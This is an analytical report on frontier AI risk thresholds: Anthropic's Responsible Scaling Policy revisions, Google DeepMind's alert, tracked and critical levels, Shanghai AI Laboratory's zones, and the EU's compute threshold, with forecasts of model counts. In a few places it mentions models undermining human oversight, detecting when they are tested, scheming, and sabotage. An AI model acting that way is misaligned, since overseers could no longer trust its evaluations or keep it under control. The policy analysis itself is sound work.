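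Nine months later Anthropic said it had been in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but those results were also ambiguous, and stronger models are released before such studies finish.

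ASL-3 worked well as a trigger for safeguards. Anthropic says that it pushed the company to build better classifiers, and that the costs were reasonable. It was much less useful for persuading others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act, but found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case". Any precautionary designation has this drawback, because a doubt that leads a company to protect its model won't easily convince others.

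### What version 3.0 removed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, dropped the series of future safety levels. Anthropic gave three reasons: the zone of ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that one company could hardly meet alone. For example, the research organisation RAND calls SL5, a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

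The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer would make a strong argument that its safeguards contain the risk, instead of following lists of controls for future models. "ASL-3" remains the name of protections that Anthropic already has. The policy also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals and a Risk Report every three to six months.

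Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also redrew the thresholds:

- The old policy covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The new one covers only chemical and biological weapons and divides them in two. Anthropic's system cards call the thresholds CB-1, for help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones.
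- The old policy had two AI research thresholds. A model reached the lower, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. The new policy has one, for a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into a single year.
- A new category covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, especially inside AI companies.
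- References to cyber operations are gone. The old policy had listed them only as a capability under active assessment.

The single AI research threshold matches the old AI R&D-5, so Anthropic in effect removed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Under the old rules, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had mitigated the risks of models pursuing their own goals.

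The policy now has no threshold for cyber risk, the domain where OpenAI has made its most prominent designations. According to *Overview*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic still restricted that model because of its offensive potential, giving it to vetted partners in spring 2026 instead of releasing it generally. An outsider could not have expected that decision from the policy's thresholds.

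### A reason not to declare

A cautious developer that is uncertain about risk tends to designate too many models, but the consequences of a designation can make it reluctant to designate them. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, reports this as one of the justifications for rewriting the policy.

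An empty top tier may therefore mean that no model is dangerous enough to need it, or that its safeguards are too difficult or expensive to implement. Anthropic's record fits either explanation. The company activated ASL-3, which it could implement, while still unsure that the model required it. When it dropped the tier system, it had not reached ASL-4, which it might have been unable to implement. But its models may also not have been capable enough to require that level.

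The old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. According to Williams and Freund, keeping the pause commitment and relying on this clause would also have given the company reason to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

Their main worry about the rewrite is that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and they expect a weaker reaction to a Risk Report that finds the risk too high but justifies deployment anyway. They also point out that Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them, but now promises weaker ones that it will strengthen if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. RAND's SL4 security,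 meant to keep state-level attackers from stealing weights, is now only a recommendation to the industry. In most of the new reporting, Anthropic is assessing itself, since independent review is required only in narrow conditions.

Even so, they came to view the rewrite more positively as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, the existing protections stayed in place, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. These are persuasive reasons for dropping the promise to pause but weaker ones for dropping the thresholds, because Anthropic could have stopped promising to pause and still kept AI R&D-4 as a threshold that required it to report.

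### The novel-weapons threshold before and after 26 May

Anthropic reworded CB-2 in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026.

| | Version 3.0 | From version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier |
| Whom it helps | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
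| How much of the work | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole path from designing the agent to spreading it |
| Size of the harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Compared with what | Not stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Under the new wording, the harm can be less severe, but the model must provide more help. The definition no longer covers a model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work on something far worse than COVID-19 without replacing the specialist the team lacks, but it now covers one that does replace the specialist for a weapon about as bad as COVID-19.

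For current models the condition on help probably matters more. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, found that most of Anthropic's case rests on models failing to supply strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. A model with those failings could not replace an expert but could still be a significant help. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that the new wording would better track the threat it was concerned about. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of companies' published terms, records that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 presented the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision.

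On 9 June, fourteen days after the change, Anthropic published its findings on Claude Mythos 5. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, but said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear. The timing doesn't show why Anthropic changed the wording, and outsiders can't tell from the finding whether Anthropic would have reached a different conclusion under the old wording.

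*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds. In 2025, the company responded to its doubts about Opus 4 by activating a named level. With Mythos 5, it again protected against a risk it could not confidently exclude, but formally determined that the model had not reached CB-2, so a count of designations would include only the first decision.

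### The findings since version 3.0

The table gives Anthropic's findings on six Claude models under the third version of the policy.

| Date | Model | Chemical and biological weapons | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | Mythos Preview | CB-1 likely crossed; CB-2 not crossed | Not crossed, with less confidence than before |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | CB-1 capabilities; CB-2 not crossed, "much less clear" | Well below human engineers |
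| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Limited help to people who lack the ability | Not crossed |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | CB-1 capabilities; CB-2 not crossed | Not crossed |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | CB-1 capabilities; CB-2 not crossed, with some uncertainty | Well below human researchers and engineers |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 not crossed | Not crossed, but uncertain |

CB-1 still separates some models. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5, a smaller model, gave only limited help to would-be weapon makers, but a few weeks later it treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. CB-1 does not separate the strongest models from one another, because they all have it and none has CB-2. Anthropic's assessments of these models differ in how confidently they rule out CB-2. For example, Anthropic concluded with "some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 lacked CB-2 capabilities.

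thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the latest model falls short of CB-2 but wanted to know what result would have counted as crossing it. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The label was no help in seeing that increase. In thezvi's opinion these judgements come down to "vibes", although most of them turn out well.

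Safeguards depend on the product as well as the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A single set of findings therefore covers two products with different protections.

### A threshold met by forecast

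Anthropic has reworded its AI research threshold twice since version 3.0. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (April 2026) clarified that the threshold concerns the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of that rate and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall, a doubled rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. The threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

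Version 3.4, from July, made the doubling test harder to pass. Progress must now also be twice the fastest extended rate that Anthropic had seen without significant help from AI. If progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI tools, and the tools keep it at the former rate, it is twice as fast as it would otherwise be. That satisfies the April comparison but not the new requirement. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI. It conceded that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

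The revised test soon produced a borderline result. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much.

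On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. thezvi disputes the card's finding, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3.

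A company has good reason to act on a forecast, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them and waiting for proof of acceleration means acting late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. The company has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and its redactions kept METR from publishing some of the relevant figures.

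The declaration also fits the argument about incentives. Under the third version of the policy, crossing this threshold mostly commits Anthropic to projects that were already on its Roadmap, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development, so declaring it is less burdensome. But this is a single case, and a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry as of 12 November was the August Risk Report. Version 3.4 was evidently still in force.

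Anthropic says it is still evaluating what follows from having met the AI research threshold. One consequence could be outside review, which the policy requires for a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The company has now met the threshold based on models it has yet to build, but its card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, places that model below the threshold.

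## Levels below the main threshold at Google DeepMind and Shanghai AI Laboratory

OpenAI removed its two lower risk levels in 2025, and Anthropic dropped the lower of its two AI research thresholds in February 2026. By contrast, Google DeepMind, the Google subsidiary that develops the Gemini models, added a new kind of level below its main ones in April 2026. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, already had a yellow zone between its green and red zones. Levels like these might restore the distinctions that a single high threshold loses, or they might fill up with models too.

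### Critical levels and the alerts beneath them

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a policy that dates from May 2024, explains how the company sets them. Staff work out the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, then identify the minimum abilities that a model would need. Each level describes the model without safeguards. There are five:

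- In chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".
- In cybersecurity, it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to do the same.
- In harmful manipulation, an exploratory domain, it can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm on the same scale.
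- In AI research, the acceleration level applies once the company has used the model to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates.
- The automation level, also in AI research, applies if the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

None of the three misuse domains has a second critical level, so a model that only just helps with severe cyberattacks would get the same label as a far more capable one.

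Google DeepMind measures how much a model helps attackers against a static baseline, a world without generative AI. But when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it may also consider whether competitors already offer similar capabilities with weaker protections. GovAI warned that this kind of provision could increase total risk.

Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations to find out how close a model is to a critical level, and it sets an alert threshold slightly below each level. The gap, which the *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card (2026) describes as a "safety buffer", is there because full assessments happen only at intervals. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that nothing it builds before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

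When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses it more closely and makes a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. If the company finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include moving the alert threshold instead. This is a reasonable fix for an alarm that goes off too early, but outsiders can't tell it from threshold drift because the framework contains no figures for the alert thresholds. The thresholds now depend more on judgement than in February 2025, when the company tied them to a defined set of evaluations. Under version 3.1 of the framework, they may also draw on expert assessments and other information.

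### The levels added in April 2026

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, reported that the company had introduced Tracked Capability Levels on 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's change log for version 3.1 lists the new levels under the same date. The company also added a paragraph to its announcement of the previous version, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), explaining that the new levels should help it find "potential less extreme risks sooner".

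Google DeepMind's tracked levels mark capabilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting it runs in. A model reaches the second level when, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

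| | Alert threshold | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | A critical level may be reached before the next full assessment | Possible significant harm | Possible severe harm |
| Where it exists | Below each critical level | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; stealth and situational awareness | All three misuse domains and AI research |
| What follows | Closer assessment and a response plan | Safeguards, an assessment of the remaining risk, and internal approval before release | The same, plus a safety case and a recommended level of security |

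The tracked levels therefore require action. At the weapons level, staff must build safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk, and a governance body must accept that risk before a general release. At the stealth level, the company must also get approval for high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research, and periodically repeat its risk assessment. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it must add protections such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

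In the review, the GovAI staff member welcomed the new levels because they require risk management before a model reaches a critical level, but found them poorly defined. The tracked and critical levels for weapons differ essentially in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and the framework does not explain the boundary between the two. OpenAI, by contrast, gives numbers for severe harm. The staff member also noted that Google DeepMind has not said which tests would show that a model has reached the level for stealth.

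### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of AI agents, records that Google DeepMind judged Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to be below the critical levels for weapons and cybersecurity. At the time, a model reached the weapons level if it could substantially increase the ability of a "low-resourced actor" to cause a mass casualty event. The present definition includes actors with medium resources and refers to severe harm, so "not reached" had a slightly different meaning in 2025 than in 2026.

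Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity by the end of 2025, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached it in February 2026. Because of the earlier alert, Google DeepMind tested 3.1 Pro more heavily in that domain. The company found that 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than 3 Pro but still short of the critical level, so both models had the same status.

The findings were more serious for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. Google DeepMind could not rule out the model "approaching" three thresholds, according to the summary of its safety report quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The table compares these findings with those for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

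| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Approach to the critical level not ruled out |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Below the alert threshold | Approach to the critical level not ruled out, for biological information |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Below the alert threshold of an earlier, exploratory level | Approach to the tracked level not ruled out |
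| Harmful manipulation | Below the alert threshold | Not among the thresholds named in the summary |
| AI research | Below the alert threshold | Not among the thresholds named in the summary |

Google DeepMind did not state in any of these findings that a Gemini model had reached a critical level. Its wording for Argon is also weaker than OpenAI's for GPT-5, which OpenAI could not rule out had reached High. Google DeepMind could not rule out that Argon was getting close to a critical level. An alert threshold is supposed to show roughly when a model is that close, so a literal reader might take the Argon finding as an alert.

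Google's conduct suggests that it took the matter more seriously than that. It released Gemini 3.1 Pro through its consumer app and programming interfaces, but according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, it first gave Argon only to trusted cyber defenders because of the model's cyber capabilities. Paying customers were to get access later. Google also took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release access process, and the safety report describes new safeguards and a platform for monitoring agents. The finding and the restrictions came at the same time, so it isn't clear whether the level caused the restrictions or whether Google would have restricted such a strong hacking model anyway.

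Google also applies safeguards to models that have not triggered an alert. It kept safeguards against weapons misuse on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was below the alert threshold in that domain. The framework allows the company to apply safeguards before a model reaches any level. This is good for safety, but outsiders can't infer from safeguards that a model has reached a level.

The test results for 3.1 Pro show differences that the levels do not. On a set of AI research tasks, the model averaged 1.27 on a scale adjusted to human performance, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Its average was still below the alert threshold, but the model card does not give the threshold score. thezvi complained about the same problem in the Argon report, where some scores came with no indication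 of what they meant.

For Argon, the tracked level for weapons added little, because the critical level above it was already in doubt. The stealth level is harder to interpret because its definition contains the words "cannot rule out", and Google DeepMind found that it cannot rule out that Argon is approaching that level. The company is therefore uncertain whether Argon is near a point at which the company would be uncertain about human control. According to thezvi, Argon is also much more aware than earlier Gemini models of when someone is testing it, so the caution about Astra's test results applies here too.

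### Green, yellow and red

Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, using a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line marks a specific threat scenario that could lead to it. The laboratory draws these lines by considering where a model operates, where the threat comes from and which capability makes the harm possible. Developers can deploy a green model routinely as long as they keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. For a red model, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

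In July 2025 the laboratory applied these zones to 18 models from seven developers, including Alibaba, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes the tests, which included hacking challenges, faulty laboratory protocols for the models to correct, and conversations in which a model tried to change someone's opinion. No model crossed a red line.

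| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

The laboratory also tested whether groups of AI agents would work together to commit fraud, but assigned no zone because it could not judge the risk from a model's capability alone.

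The yellow zone was most informative for self-replication and deception, where it separated some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, from the rest. Every model was on the same side of the red line, so the intermediate level restored a distinction that the red line alone did not make.

By mid-2025 most models were already in Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow zone for persuasion, which may be partly because of where the laboratory set the threshold. In February 2026 Google DeepMind placed the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its alert threshold for manipulation, although on one measure of changed beliefs the odds were up to 3.6 times those of a comparison without AI. The two organisations used different tests, so their results aren't exactly comparable. But a leading model of 2026 is unlikely to have been less persuasive than most models of mid-2025, so Shanghai's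 yellow threshold is probably easier to cross, which gives an earlier warning but also means that more models reach the zone sooner.

For biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not confidently place most models in either zone, and wrote that it needed detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment before claiming more. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its ASL-3 threshold, but the laboratory was unsure about a line that was itself an early warning. Adding a lower level doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it can also be unclear whether a model has reached the lower level.

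### What an intermediate level is worth

Suppose a company labels 20 frontier models correctly and none has reached the top level. A label that shows only whether a model is at the top level has an entropy of zero. If the company adds a lower level and 10 models are in it, the entropy rises to 1 bit. If 18 models are in the new level, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if all 20 are, it is zero.

An intermediate level therefore helps separate models only while the frontier is passing through it. In cybersecurity, Gemini's alert threshold had stopped separating Google DeepMind's leading models by February 2026. It still gave the company time to prepare, since about eleven months passed between the release of Gemini 3 Pro and the finding that Argon might be approaching the critical level. The company used some of that time for extra testing.

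That time helps little if nobody has to use it. OpenAI dropped its Medium level once no rule depended on it. A level without duties does reduce the incentive problem in Anthropic's old policy, because a company has less reason to avoid declaring a level when doing so requires nothing further. But outsiders also have less reason to pay attention, unless the label helps them make their own decisions, as a damage tag on a US tornado warning is meant to do. Google DeepMind's tracked levels are a compromise. They require safeguards and approval but no safety case, so declaring one is less demanding than declaring a critical level.

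The Shanghai zones come with strict duties, but the laboratory was testing other organisations' models and could not make their developers carry them out. Thirteen of the 18 models were also open for anyone to download, and a developer can't return to controlled deployment after publishing the weights. In that evaluation, the yellow zone could serve only as a signal. But the laboratory applied the same lines to all seven developers, so its zones allow comparisons that the companies' own levels don't, such as whether a Claude model is closer to danger than a Gemini model.

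## The EU's fixed compute threshold for systemic risk

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the same lines to seven developers but could not make any of them act on the results. The European Union has that power. Its AI Act has a category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the law presumes that a model belongs there if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. This threshold is based on the amount of computation used in training, whereas the tiers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind depend on someone's judgement of what a model can do.

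### A presumption that providers can contest

The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the rule, which places a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities". The law uses computing power as a proxy for these capabilities and presumes that any model above 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life.

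A provider can contest the presumption. It must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidance on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Under the next article of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the Commission must reject arguments that the provider has not sufficiently substantiated, and the model stays in the category. Doubt therefore counts against the model, as in a precautionary designation, but no one has to test the model first.

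The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It appointed the panel only in June 2026, ten months after the duties for these models took effect, so until then it had to find any dangerous smaller models without the panel's alerts. Designating missed models and hearing challenges from providers whose models were wrongly flagged can correct the threshold's errors, but both require the case-by-case study of capabilities that a compute count was supposed to make unnecessary for most models.

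The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that can amend non-essential parts of a statute. Article 51 obliges it to do so when necessary "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold's purpose as singling out the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making at the time. The law therefore uses a fixed number to identify models that are advanced relative to others.

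### Ten more models each year

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. The newest of the 33 are from mid-2025, and Epoch does not appear to have published a later count, so the count omits GPT-5 and later models. It can be hard to tell whether a model meets even a numerical threshold, because many developers do not disclose how much computing power they used. Epoch infers some of the figures from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2.

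The models on the list differ widely in training compute. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶, or 46 times the threshold. The classification has a ceiling effect because it records only that both models are above the threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs grow by a factor of 4.6 each year. At that rate the largest run grows tenfold in about 18 months, so a developer who always trains at a tenth of the leader's scale will cross any fixed threshold about 18 months after the leader.

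In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would exceed such thresholds. They projected the world's total computing power for AI, estimated the share that developers would spend on training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the pattern of 2017–2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns are running totals, and the last counts only models released in that year.

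| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A short calculation reproduces the first of these columns. In the forecast, developers release about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run and about half as many within a factor of three, so models are spread fairly evenly across powers of ten. If n is the number of models per power of ten, F the size of the largest run and L the line, then

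new models above the line in a year = n · log₁₀(F / L).

When F grows 4.6-fold, log₁₀(F / L) rises by 0.66. With n at 15, the category gains about 10 more models each year than it did the year before. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 22 new models in 2025, so the calculation gives 32 in 2026, 42 in 2027 and 52 in 2028. Adding these to the 23 models they estimate for the end of 2024 gives 171 by the end of 2028, close to their figure of 165. The growth accelerates but is slower than exponential.

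Slower growth in training compute would not change this much. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Chip sales are only an indirect guide to the size of training runs, but training can't outgrow the supply of chips for long. If the largest run also grew only 2.5 times a year from 2026, the total for 2028 would be about 147 models. Even if the largest run stopped growing, the category would still gain about 22 models a year, because developers would keep training models of the same size.

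Kumar and Manning report that their forecast's 90% intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the method to data from those years, so this is a weaker test than it sounds. Their database covers only notable models, which makes the medians too low. But the forecast may also overcount the models the Act covers, because some may never be sold in Europe and it's unclear whether the general-purpose rules apply to video generators, three of which are on Epoch's list. So the forecast is more reliable about the direction of the trend than about the number of companies that will owe duties to the Commission.

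By these medians, about 15 of the 32 models that cross the threshold in 2026 would have used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, compared with about 15 of 48 in 2028. If the label is meant to identify the most advanced models, this is designation inflation, and it can occur without a saturated test or an over-cautious developer.

### Whether the line should move

With a fixed threshold, a developer can work out before a training run whether the stricter duties will apply, and those duties are the same for everyone above the threshold. If the threshold moved with the frontier, a company's duties would depend on what its rivals were training, which they may not disclose. Kumar and Manning add that compute is easier to measure than other inputs and correlates with capability, which makes it a useful first filter.

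The case for a moving threshold is mostly about the regulator's capacity. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would cover any new model larger than the largest existing one or within a factor of ten of it, with the comparison updated every three months. The rule would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, and a regulator could plan its staffing around that number. With a fixed threshold, the regulator must either keep hiring or spend less time on each model.

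The objection to a relative threshold is that it exempts models that are as dangerous as they ever were. If frontier training compute grew 4.6-fold a year, an exact copy of Grok-3 would fall below the threshold after 18 months, although it could do everything the original could. A single very large training run can also exempt many models at once. Epoch gives a compute figure for 25 of its 33 models, and only six of those reach a tenth of Grok-3's. By Epoch's rough estimate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet does not, although Anthropic thought it worth testing how much the model could help novices with biological weapons.

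Kumar and Manning leave the choice open because it depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute scale or its position relative to the frontier. For weapons and cyberattacks, the risk depends mostly on absolute scale, because a larger model elsewhere doesn't make a dangerous one safer. A weaker model adds little danger if a stronger one is just as easy to misuse, but a FLOP count doesn't measure how easy other models are to misuse.

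Better algorithms also make it harder for a fixed threshold to track absolute danger, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch cites estimates of this improvement from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Over three years, that cuts the compute needed to match a given model by a factor of between about 6 and 150. A model equal to GPT-4 would then need between 1.4 × 10²³ and 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, both below the threshold. The Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep catching models of GPT-4's ability, but raise it to single out the most advanced models.

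GPT-4's ability may not be the right standard for systemic risk, and few people would now call a model at that level dangerous. But the Commission can't settle whether to raise or lower the compute threshold until it decides what the threshold is meant to identify.

### The higher lines in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both define a frontier model using a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's. California also reserves its heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

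These thresholds are also fixed, so they differ from Europe's mainly in timing. Kumar and Manning took their 10²⁶ threshold from a Biden-era export rule, but the count is the same whichever law uses it. They forecast that 24 models will exceed 10²⁶ by the end of 2026, 47 by the end of 2027 and 81 by the end of 2028. The counts for 10²⁵ two years earlier are almost the same (23, 45 and 77), so a tenfold higher threshold delays the growth in the count by about two years.

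Epoch's median estimate is somewhat higher, at around 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 are about 10 and 80. California's revenue test probably does more than the compute threshold to limit how many companies have heavy duties, but it also exempts small companies that train dangerous models from those duties.

### Tiers that developers write for themselves

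The Act has no further levels above 10²⁵ FLOP, but the Code of Practice calls for developers to define their own. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, the developer always assesses four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines tiers by capability, describes the protections each tier requires, and estimates when its models may reach the higher tiers. METR notes that the code does not prescribe the tier definitions.

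METR's sample tier for cyber offence is more concrete than most of the companies' own tiers. A model reaches it when it can solve hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, with a 50% success rate. The developer must then secure the model's weights against most malicious attackers and verify the identity of anyone who uses its advanced cyber functions. This measure could saturate like any other, but an outsider could at least check it.

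OpenAI may now need a new cyber offence tier to meet the code's requirement for an unreached tier. Three of its models are Critical in cybersecurity, a level that closely matches the top cyber tier of its Frontier Governance Framework. Unless OpenAI has already added a higher tier, the code would require one. But developers define their own tiers, so OpenAI could comply by adding one so remote that it would never trigger anything.

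METR's template also uses a relative threshold, requiring strong security only for models at least as capable as one whose weights anyone can download. This is a better relative rule than a fixed distance from the largest training run, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. However, it doesn't reduce the danger from the free model.

### No revision by late November 2026

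Most pressure to change the threshold has come from governments that want it raised. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, for the news service MLex, that France and Germany had pushed for an increase to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and having a way to rebut the presumption. At 10²⁶ FLOP, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would remain in the category, out of the 25 models with a compute figure on Epoch's list. Both listed models from the French company Mistral would leave it.

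The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), drawing on MLex's reporting, describes an internal note from early 2026 that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, and that tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months.

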